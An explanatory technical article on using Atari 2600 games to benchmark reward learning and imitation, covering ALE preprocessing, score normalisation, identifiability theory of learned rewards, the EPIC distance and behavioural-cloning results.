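# Atari games as a benchmark for reward learning and imitation from high-dimensional observations

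## Why Atari games are used to test learning without a given reward

Games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, are a standard test in reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) gets better at a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Usually the reward is the game's points. To test learning without a given reward, researchers withhold the points and give the agent only the screen images and some information from people, either recordings of someone playing or judgements about which of two stretches of play is better. After training, they use the points to grade the result.

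Researchers hide the score from the agent because most tasks outside games have no score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) note that for many tasks people cannot write the goal as a formula, though they can demonstrate what they want or recognise it when it happens. An Atari game with its score hidden from the agent stands in for such a task, and researchers can still use the score to check what the agent has learned.

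### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) introduced the software used in this work. The software, known as ALE, is built around an emulator, a program that reproduces the old console on a modern computer. It gives an agent a picture, a joystick and a score, which is roughly what a player had. The picture is 210 by 160 pixels, with a palette of 128 colours. The joystick allows up to 18 actions (eight directions or none, each with or without the fire button), although many games respond to fewer. After each action, the emulator returns a new picture and the change in score, which is the reward. An episode begins from the game's opening state and normally ends when the player loses the last life.

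The platform offers dozens of games, and researchers expect an agent to handle as many as possible without hints about any particular one. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) established this approach. It introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play directly from the images, and kept its design and settings the same across seven games. The network had no access to the emulator's internal memory, which stores the exact position of every object.

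### From the screen to 28,224 numbers

Raw Atari images are large and awkward to learn from, so nearly every experiment simplifies them first. The procedure has changed little since 2013, and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a current version.

The console draws 60 frames a second. The agent chooses an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, and the emulator repeats that action in between. Repeating actions speeds up training because an emulator step takes far less computation than a decision by the network.

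*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that Atari programmers often drew an object only on every other frame, and that the slow-fading phosphors of 1970s televisions hid the flicker. A single captured frame may therefore lack a ghost or a missile that a player would have seen. The software next compares the last two of the four frames and keeps the larger value at each pixel, which generally restores the missing object.

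The software then converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one shade of grey, using the weighted sum Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. It next shrinks the image to 84 by 84 pixels. Mnih and colleagues had shrunk theirs to 110 by 84 and cropped a square from it, only because their graphics-processor code required square images.

Finally the software stacks the four most recent pictures. One still image of *Pong* does not reveal which way the ball is travelling, and several in a row do. Since each picture stands for four frames of play, the stack covers 16 frames, as *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out, or about a quarter of a second. The size of one observation is then

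84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) compares the size of an Atari observation with the 376 numbers that describe the state of Humanoid, a simulated walking robot. Humanoid was one of the harder tasks on which researchers had tested methods for learning rewards, and the Atari observation is 75 times as large. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio overstates the difference in difficulty, since an agent can play *Pong* knowing only where the paddles and ball are, how fast they are moving and what the score is. But the agent isn't given those quantities and has to find them among thousands of pixels, of which the ball occupies only a handful.

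The score usually remains visible after this processing, because many games print it on the screen. A network that is supposed to infer the reward from human input could instead learn to read the digits. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) classes scores and life counters as display elements, separate from game objects, and lets users filter them out of the agent's input. Experimenters who work with images can blank the part of the screen that shows the score, which is called score masking.

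### Learning with a reward, and without one

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Mnih and colleagues define the return at step t as

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … , up to the end of the game,

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point. Discounting belongs to training. The final grade is the plain sum of the points in an episode, and Machado and colleagues report that agents tend to do better on that plain sum when they train on the discounted one.

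DQN reaches its policy by estimating, for each observation s and action a, a value Q(s, a): the return to expect from taking action a now and playing as well as possible afterwards. The best such values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next observation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action after it. Training pushes the network's estimates towards agreement with this equation, and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, with an occasional random move so that it discovers alternatives. The letter r is the only place where the goal enters. If a researcher puts a different reward function there, the same machinery will pursue a different goal.

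Learning from people makes use of this. A demonstration is a recording of play, and the simplest way to use one is behavioural cloning: a network learns to predict which action the demonstrator took on each screen, and no reward is involved. Ibarz and colleagues object that an agent confined to imitation cannot go much beyond the person it copies. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a longer route. It asks which reward function would explain the demonstrator's choices, and then trains an agent on that function. Many versions assume that the demonstrator is good but fallible, and chooses an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value:

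probability of a, given s ∝ exp(Q(s, a)).

Under this assumption, an occasional blunder is not evidence that the demonstrator wanted to blunder, so an agent that optimises the inferred reward may outplay the demonstrator. However, many different reward functions explain the same behaviour, a difficulty that Tucker and colleagues trace back to the earliest work on the method.

Preference comparison requires less skill from the annotator, who watches two short clips of the agent's play and picks the better one. A network then learns a reward function that gives the preferred clips higher total reward. Someone who could never finish a game of *Seaquest* can still tell which of two clips shows better play. Both methods produce a learned reward, a function that replaces r in the equations above. The true reward is the one the experimenter treats as correct, normally the change in game score at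 each step.

### The reasons researchers give

Some reasons for using Atari games predate reward learning. Machado and colleagues list three merits: the games vary enough to demand general competence, people find them interesting and hard, and an independent party made them, so the experimenter could not tailor the tasks to a method. The third merit matters especially here because the scoring rules of a game like *Breakout* are older than the algorithms under test, whereas researchers who build a simulated robotics task commonly write its reward as well. Researchers still choose which games to use. Ibarz and colleagues used six games from earlier studies and added three (*Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*) because an agent that explores at random seldom finds their rewards. They left out *Space Invaders* because they had no demonstrations for it.

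Tucker and colleagues chose video games because they have larger observations and more abrupt rewards than simulated robot tasks. A robot task typically rewards forward speed or closeness to a goal, which change smoothly, so a small error in the learned reward function usually has a small effect. In a shooting game, missing the target by one pixel makes the difference between earning points and earning none. Demonstrations can be abrupt too. A good player may swerve left or right around an obstacle, and it hardly matters which. A crude learner that sees both in similar situations might give them similar rewards, and the agent it trains may then drift down the middle into the obstacle.

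People can also play these games, and many have recorded their play. Tucker and colleagues note that by 2018 one group had collected a dataset of human Atari play and another had trained agents from YouTube videos of expert players. A few episodes may be enough for a useful experiment. Ibarz and colleagues found that a fifth of their demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly.

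Atari games are suited to testing reward learning mainly because they have a true reward, the game's points. Ibarz and colleagues name two uses for it. Researchers can measure objectively how well an agent learned a game such as *Breakout*, and a program called a synthetic labeller can answer preference comparisons in a person's place by choosing the clip that earned more points. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time, and one training run on their full schedule needed 6,800 comparisons. At 300 an hour, a person would spend nearly 23 hours watching clips for that run. Their main experiments covered nine games, three ways of using comparisons, four label quantities and three repeats of each, for a total of 324 runs, which few laboratories would attempt with human annotators alone.

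Another reason to use Atari games in 2018 was that reward learning lagged so far behind ordinary reinforcement learning on them. Tucker and colleagues noted that ordinary reinforcement learning already beat humans on about 70% of Atari games, while no inverse reinforcement learning algorithm had reached human level on any. On the same games, programs could pursue a known objective very well but were poor at working out what the objective was.

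### From human input to game score

An experiment of this kind is a chain with four links:

human input → learned reward → trained policy → game score

A network learns a reward function from people's demonstrations or judgements, and reinforcement learning uses that function to train a policy. The experimenter then records the policy's score in the game. This score directly measures the trained policy, so conclusions about the learned reward have to be inferred from it, and conclusions about what people wanted require a further inference.

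An agent's score can misrepresent the quality of a learned reward in either direction. A good learned reward may still lead to a poor score if the reinforcement learning is too weak to exploit it. This is plausible in a game like *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent must make a long sequence of correct moves before it earns any points. A good score may also come partly from something other than the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues first trained their policy to copy the demonstrations, and they kept a term favouring the demonstrator's actions in its objective throughout training, so part of the final score could have come from imitation. They controlled for this with a comparison agent that learned from the demonstrations alone, and their full method beat it in every game but *Private Eye*.

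A synthetic labeller compares clips using the game's true reward, which also determines the agent's final score. A high score therefore shows that the method can recover the game's points from those comparisons, but not that it can learn what a person intends, because no person took part. Ibarz and colleagues used synthetic labels for most of their runs and paid human contractors to label a smaller set.

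The benchmark treats a game's score as the true reward by convention, but the score matches what a person would want from the agent better in some games than in others. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting a series of small rewards while ignoring what human players would regard as the object of the game. Bellemare and colleagues had already observed that people often play for something other than points.

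### Putting scores on one scale

Points also mean different things in different games. A *Pong* score runs from −21 to 21, while *Chopper Command* can run to 999,900, as Fan (2021) observes in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*. Researchers therefore convert points into a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random),

where "random" is the average score of an agent that presses buttons at random and "human" is a reference score from a person. Random play comes out at 0 and the human reference at 1. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, gave the same formula as a percentage when DeepMind published its results for DQN on 49 games, with a professional games tester as the human.

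In *Breakout*, random play averages 1.7 points and the professional 30.5, according to the reference values that *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game and practises inside it, scored 10 points after only 100,000 decisions, which the formula converts to (10 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 8.3 / 28.8, or about 0.29. The table applies the formula to that result and to three others for the same agent, which *NASDAQ* (2026) lists.

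| Game | Random play | Human reference | DreamerV3 | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,118 | 0.13 |
| Battle Zone | 2,360.0 | 37,187.5 | 20,300 | 0.52 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 82 | 6.83 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 10 | 0.29 |

The mean of the four normalised scores is 1.94, nearly twice the human level, although the agent is below the human in three of the games. *Boxing* alone raises the mean above the human level, because the professional won that game by only 12 points. The median is 0.40. Fan recommends that researchers report both the mean and the median for this kind of reason. Fan adds that the human reference is too low, because world records are far above it, so a score of 1 should not be taken as the limit of human ability.

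### Where ordinary reinforcement learning stands

Agents trained with the true reward now play Atari games very well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) describe ALE as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind and credit work from 2020 with superhuman performance in all the games. That work used a lot of data. According to Fan, Agent57, the best-known of the 2020 agents, trained on 100 billion frames, equal to 52.7 years of uninterrupted play.

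More recent agents need far less play. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports mean human-normalised scores after 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play, of 3.74 for DreamerV3 and 0.25 for the original DQN. After 100,000 decisions, less than two hours of play, DreamerV3 averages 1.25 across the 26 games of a benchmark for learning from little data. In *AtariBench* (2026), specialised agents, each trained on a single game, ranked ahead of all the current general-purpose vision-language models tested in 14 of 16 games, in 30-second trials.

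These results provide a baseline for reward learning. If an agent plays a game well when trained on the true reward but badly when trained on a learned one, with the same algorithm and amount of training, the learned reward is the first thing to check.

Even when an agent scores high on the true reward, it can be unclear what it has learned. Delfosse and colleagues tested trained agents on altered games that should be easier, or at least no harder, for a person. For example, they stopped the cars in *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a road, and removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from *Kangaroo*. Every type of agent they tested scored lower across the set of altered games. In *Pong*, agents had learned to place their paddle by watching the opponent's, which normally tracks the ball, and they played worse when the opponent stood still.

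## What theory says a score can show about a learned reward

Even if an agent trained on a learned reward scores as well at *Breakout* as one trained on the game's points, the learned reward may differ from the points, because many reward functions lead to the same play. Theorists have worked out which reward functions a given kind of data can distinguish, and what else must hold before a learned reward can be relied on for anything beyond the agent that was tested.

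### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. The set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. Its simplest member is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal because all of them earn nothing. This reward is consistent with any recording but gives a new agent nothing to learn from. To avoid such solutions, Ng and Russell added heuristics that favour a reward under which the observed policy clearly outperforms the alternatives.

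Ruling out the zero reward leaves plenty of others. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every return by ten and leaves the order of the policies alone. A less obvious change is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state of the game a number, its potential, and replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

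The agent now collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Take a game with three states, A → B → C, in which reaching C earns 1 and ends the game, and the move from A to B earns nothing. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the potentials of A, B and C be 0, 5 and 0. The shaped rewards are

A → B: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5
B → C: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4.

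The discounted return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the shaped one.

An agent trained on the shaped values would still go to C, although someone who looked only at those values might think that B was the goal and C a trap. If the agent could also wait at B, each step of waiting would earn 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and waiting forever would add up to −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5. Moving on to C earns −4, which is better by 1, the same margin as under the true reward.

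The potentials cancel in longer games too. After T steps, only the potentials of the first and last states remain, as γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The first state is the same whatever the policy, but the last one matters if the game can end, as Atari games do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires the potential to be zero in any state that ends the game. If losing the last life led to a state with a potential of 10, the agent would receive a bonus for losing, and the bonus would be larger after discounting the sooner it lost.

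Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the rules of the game. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) restate the theorem and its converse, which is that any other addition to the reward will change the optimal policies for some reward and some set of rules. They therefore count two rewards as equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a shaping term.

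### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Some kinds of human input narrow the set of possible rewards much further than others. Skalse and colleagues worked out how far each kind narrows it with unlimited data, assuming a finite number of states, fixed rules and a correct model of how the person makes choices. Even then, two rewards that would produce the same data can't be told apart. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in its intended use, such as finding the best policy.

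| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Play by an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the demonstrator visits |
| Play by a fallible demonstrator who follows the exponential rule | Potential shaping; changes to the outcomes of an action that keep their average; anything on transitions that play cannot reach |
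| Comparisons of clips, with more mistakes when the clips are close in value | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Comparisons of clips, with no mistakes | The scale of the reward in every game; in some games, everything but the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

Oddly, a labeller who makes mistakes reveals more than one who makes none. In the usual model, the probability of preferring clip 2 to clip 1 is

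exp(G₂) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two clips. A labeller prefers the better clip 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2, so the rate of mistakes measures the size of the difference. A labeller who never errs reveals only which clip is better.

A learned reward that ranks outcomes correctly can still favour the wrong action when outcomes are uncertain. In a one-move game, for example, the player can take 2 points or gamble on an even chance of 3 points or none. The gamble is worth 1.5 points on average, so the player should take the 2 points. A learned reward of 5, 2 and 0 for outcomes of 3, 2 and 0 points keeps the right order but values the gamble at 2.5, so it favours gambling. A synthetic labeller that always picks the higher-scoring clip supplies only the order. Longer clips help, because comparing two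 2-point events with one 3-point event would expose the error. The two events score more in the game, 4 points to 3, but the learned reward gives them 4 against 5.

The strong result for fallible labellers relies on comparisons between clips of any length, even a single step against an empty clip. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on clip length to future work. If the two clips always have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both returns by the same amount, so no comparison can reveal it. In a game that can end, however, the constant can change the agent's best strategy. If it is positive and large enough, the agent does best to stay alive without scoring, and if it is negative and large enough, the agent does best to lose quickly.

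Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets are finite and that human demonstrators are rarely optimal and rarely make mistakes exactly as the exponential rule predicts. Their results give the most a method could learn from each source under idealized assumptions, and an actual method may learn much less.

### A perfect fit to the recordings and a bad policy

With finite data, a learned reward can match the true one everywhere in the recordings and still train a bad policy. Suppose the chain also has a state D. Moving from A to D ends the game and earns nothing, and none of the recorded players made that move. Suppose the learned reward is exactly right for the other two moves but assigns a reward of 2 to the move from A to D.

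| Move | Times recorded | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B → C | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| A → D | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The learned reward has no error on the 10,000 recorded moves. It assigns a return of 0.9 to going to C and 2 to going to D, so an agent that optimises it goes to D and scores zero. The agent's regret, the true return it gives up compared with the best policy, is 0.9, the maximum possible in this game.

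A little more data might not help. If one recorded move in 10,000 went from A to D and the learned reward still overvalued it by 2, the mean squared error would be 4 / 10,000 = 0.0004, which looks like an excellent fit. The average weights each move by how often the recorded players made it, but the new agent makes whichever moves have the highest learned return, and an overvalued move is likely to be among them.

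Human comparisons have the same weakness. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves this with four actions whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. People compare the first two actions many times, but the second and third only once. That one comparison comes out wrong with a probability of about 0.27. When it does, the reward that best fits the data overrates a feature that the first two actions share, and the agent may choose one of them instead of the fourth, losing at least 1 in reward. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however many times people compare the first two actions.

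The proof also includes a remedy, pessimism, which means rating each option by the lowest value the data allow. The fourth action differs from the third in the same feature that separates the first from the second, and the data contain many comparisons of that feature. The expected loss of a pessimistic learner therefore shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is far simpler than a neural network that takes screen images as input.

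*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) derives upper bounds on regret for agents that trust the learned reward and for agents that are pessimistic about it. Both bounds depend on how well the data cover the relevant actions, and neither limits regret when the coefficient that measures coverage is infinite. Even this recent work therefore gives no guarantee about parts of the game that the data leave out.

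### Three claims about a learned reward

Researchers who report a high score may mean any of three things: that the policy scores well, that the learned reward ranks policies correctly in this game, or that it would still rank them correctly if the game changed.

Running a policy for enough episodes can establish that it scores well, but the learned reward may still be poor. Gleave and colleagues found an example in a simulated maze, where a point has to travel round a wall to a goal. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a reward network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's while the agent trains to earn that reward. Two versions of the method produced agents with average returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as the −5.19 of an agent trained on the true reward. But new agents trained on the finished rewards averaged −27.3 and −30.7. McKinney,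 Duan and colleagues call this a relearning failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

Showing that a learned reward ranks policies correctly requires evidence about policies other than the one that was trained, including mediocre and bad ones. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach any of three states, X, Y and Z. The user prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but the learned reward ranks X first and Z above Y. The agent still goes to X and gets the maximum score. Errors lower in the ranking matter because training seldom finds the best policy, and Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole order for that reason. An agent that never learns to reach X might go to Z when it could have reached Y. A low score would not refute the claim about ranking, since weak reinforcement learning may be the cause.

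The claim that the ranking would hold in a changed game requires even more, because the learned reward has to be right about transitions that never happened in the original game. If the new game makes X unreachable, the agent with full marks goes straight to Z, the user's last choice. Tucker and colleagues note that, given unlimited data, an early inverse reinforcement learning method could match the demonstrator in the original environment and still do arbitrarily badly under different rules.

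A learned reward that has the right average for every action in the original game can still fail when the game changes. For example, if a shot hits its target half the time and the true reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, a learned reward of −9 for a hit and 10 for a miss has the same average, 0.5, so demonstrations cannot rule it out. If the game then changes so that every shot hits, the true reward for shooting rises to 1 and the learned one drops to −9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new rules differ from the old, a reward that fits the old game perfectly can give an action any average value. The theorem applies to rewards that depend on what happens after an action, as game points do. Clip comparisons can avoid the problem in this example because they can show hits and misses separately.

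How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is for, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives a way to measure it. Most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli would consider all of them and choose the policy whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose that X is worth 3 and that the demonstrations don't show whether Y is worth 2 and Z is worth 1, or the reverse. In the original game the agent goes to X, so the ambiguity causes no loss. If X is out of reach, always choosing Y or always choosing Z could lose 1. Tossing a coin between them loses 0.5 on average whichever is worth more, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss. The demonstrations are therefore sufficient for the original game but not for the one without X. So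 far, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers only a narrower task, judging how much better one policy is than another.

Demonstrations from more than one version of a game can reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that observing the same demonstrator under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments helps, if the demonstrator's choices are random in a particular way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environments. The learner first requests demonstrations in each available version in turn, then in whichever version would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. The paper proves that the worst loss across those versions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. For versions outside the set, some error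 may never go away. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

Delfosse and colleagues built variations of this kind for *Freeway* and *Pong* to test trained agents, so the idea could be applied to Atari. The guarantee would not apply as it stands, because it requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features and a demonstrator whose degree of randomness is at least approximately known.

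### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing a learned reward with the true one directly, without training an agent. Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling.

The first step removes the shaping. EPIC replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

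where the states S and S′ and the action A are random draws that have nothing to do with one another. A potential that raises or lowers R(s, a, s′) has an equal and opposite effect on the averages, so it cancels out.

The chain from A to C shows the cancellation. Let every jump into C earn 1, wherever it starts, and draw the states with equal probability. Under the true reward, the average reward for leaving any state is 1/3, and the formula subtracts 1/3 from every value: A → B becomes −0.33 and B → C becomes 0.67. Under the shaped reward, the averages for leaving A, B and C are 1.83, −3.17 and 1.83, with an overall average of 0.17. The formula then gives

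A → B: 4.5 + 0.9 × (−3.17) − 1.83 − 0.9 × 0.17 = −0.33
B → C: −4 + 0.9 × 1.83 + 3.17 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.67.

The second step removes the scale. EPIC takes a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards across the sample. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for perfect opposition.

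A small distance guarantees limited regret. If an agent optimises the learned reward perfectly, the true return it gives up is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward and K measures how much more often the best policies for the two rewards make any given transition than the sample contains it. The guarantee extends to changed rules, provided that the sample covers the transitions that occur under them. It is a loose one. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier in front of K × ‖R‖ × distance is already 1,600, and with an even sample K can be as large as the square of the number of states times the number of actions. The limit also works in one direction only, since two rewards can be far apart and still lead to equally good policies. *STARC* (2023) goes further and proves that no measure built like EPIC meets the standard it calls soundness.

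In practice, EPIC predicted training results better than the loose bound might suggest. Gleave and colleagues tested it in the maze on several learned rewards and on Mirage, a reward they designed to defeat it. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a larger reward than the goal does. The table shows each reward's distance from the true one for three samples of transitions, and the true return of agents trained on it in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

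| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, expert play | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
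| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the two with small distances trained good agents and the other two trained bad ones, even after the wall moved. Mirage fits that pattern only when its distance is measured on the mixture. On random play it looks closer to the true reward than either of the good learned rewards, and on expert play it looks perfect, because both kinds of player rarely visit the spot where it is wrong. EPIC does not require training an agent, but it can miss errors on transitions that are absent from its data, like the unrecorded move to D in the chain example.

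EPIC also needs a true reward for comparison, and tasks outside games seldom have one. Michaud, Gleave and Russell raise this objection in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They examined learned rewards directly and found some that compute the wrong thing yet still train successful agents. Gleave and colleagues suggest two partial substitutes for the true reward. Researchers could use a reward fitted to a large human dataset, and the error this introduces would be no larger than that reward's distance from the true one. They could also compare rewards learned by different methods and place more trust in those that agree.

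Atari games supply a true reward, but the first step of EPIC is awkward to apply to them. It pairs unrelated states, so the learned reward must be evaluated on jumps from one screen to another that could never follow it. The emulator has no score for these jumps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that such pairs lie outside the data the reward network was trained on, where its output is unreliable.

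A simpler check is to correlate the learned and true returns of whole episodes, which requires only real play. Gleave and colleagues show that reward shaping can give this correlation almost any value when episodes start from different states. This matters less in Atari, where episodes normally start from the same state. But the correlation covers only the sampled episodes, so a strong correlation among ordinary games doesn't show how the learned reward would score play that nobody has recorded.

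## Experiments that copy demonstrated play

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from a recording. The network gives each joystick action a probability on every recorded screen, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss,

loss = average over recorded screens of −log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to the recorded action a on screen s. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. This is ordinary image classification with up to 18 classes, and the network doesn't play at all during training.

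### How small errors grow

The loss averages over screens the player reached, but a trained clone has to act on the screens it reaches itself. Suppose a clone of a good *Breakout* player moves the paddle slightly late. The ball is now lower, relative to the paddle, than the player ever let it get. The recordings contain no such screen, so the clone's next action is more likely to be wrong, and the one after that even more likely.

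In the worst case, every decision a clone makes after its first error is also wrong. Suppose it errs on one decision in 1,000 while it is on familiar screens. A game of 1,000 decisions (a little over a minute) would then contain about 368 bad decisions on average, which is the sum of 1 − 0.999^t for t from 1 to 1,000. If errors did no lasting damage, the average would be one. Doubling the length of the game raises the worst-case figure to about 1,136. In real games, a player who drifts off course can often recover, but a clone with 99.9% accuracy on the recordings may still play badly.

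One remedy is to ask the demonstrator what to do on the screens that the clone reaches, and add the answers to the training data. DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) works this way. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, object that it needs an expert available throughout training. A trained agent can easily fill that role, but a person would have to label many screens of the clone's bad play.

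### Clones of human players

Hester and colleagues ran cloning on more games than anyone before them. Cloning was a baseline for their main method, DQfD, which combines demonstrations with the game's own reward. One person played each of 42 randomly chosen games three to twelve times. At 15 decisions a second, the recordings ran from about 6 minutes (*Road Runner*) to 84 minutes (*Q\*bert*). The table shows seven of the games, with the scores of an agent that learned from the true reward without demonstrations.

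| Game | Worst recording | Best recording | Clone | Agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 17 | 79 | 3.5 | 275.0 |
| Pong | −12 | 0 | −20.4 | 16.7 |
| Q\*bert | 80,700 | 99,450 | 5,133.8 | 20,693.7 |
| Seaquest | 56,510 | 101,120 | 195.6 | 1,862.5 |
| Road Runner | 8,400 | 20,200 | 8,794.9 | 51,688.4 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 | 34,900 | 576.3 | 0.1 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 | 74,456 | 43,047.8 | 154.3 |

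The clones did not match the best recording in any of the 42 games, and they beat the worst one in only seven. Still, in four games (*Bowling*, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall* and *Private Eye*) the clone outscored the agent that had the true reward. In the last three, an agent that explores at random rarely finds any points, but a clone can copy a player who has already found them. *Private Eye* is also the game in which Ibarz and colleagues' full method failed to beat learning from demonstrations alone.

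Hester and colleagues offer another reason for the poor results besides drift. In most games, the network could not predict all of the player's actions even in the recordings it had trained on. They suggest that people may use information missing from the network's input, such as what happened more than a quarter of a second ago.

Larger collections of human play did not help much at first. For *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (2017), Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues put an Atari emulator on a web page and recorded visitors' play. The dataset contains 2,367 episodes of five games, about 45 hours in all. The players' skill varied widely, with scores in *Q\*bert* ranging from 25 to 41,425. The researchers then trained agents using the part of DQfD that needs no further play. This method uses the recorded rewards as well as the actions, so the agents had more information to learn from than a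 pure clone.

Agents trained on all the data scored below random play in three of the five games. Training on only the top 5% of episodes raised the *Q\*bert* score from 146 to 545, compared with 162 for random play. In *Video Pinball*, the best agent scored 24,351, below the random score of about 30,400.

In *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) got much better results with pure cloning on a later copy of the same data. They found that the recordings had a timing fault, because a player takes a fraction of a second to react and the recorder therefore pairs each action with a later screen than the one that prompted it. Pairing each action with the screen from five frames (83 milliseconds) earlier clearly raised scores in *Q\*bert*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Space Invaders*. The next table gives their best result in each game,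 with the average of the top 5% of episodes as the human reference.

| Game | Random play | Human reference | Best clone | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 173.3 | 12,902.5 | 811.7 | 0.05 |
| Video Pinball | 22,622.4 | 34,880.1 | 21,715.0 | −0.07 |
| Q\*bert | 162.9 | 23,464.0 | 9,691.6 | 0.41 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 4,740.2 | 1,812.1 | 0.38 |
| Space Invaders | 158.8 | 1,775.9 | 564.9 | 0.25 |

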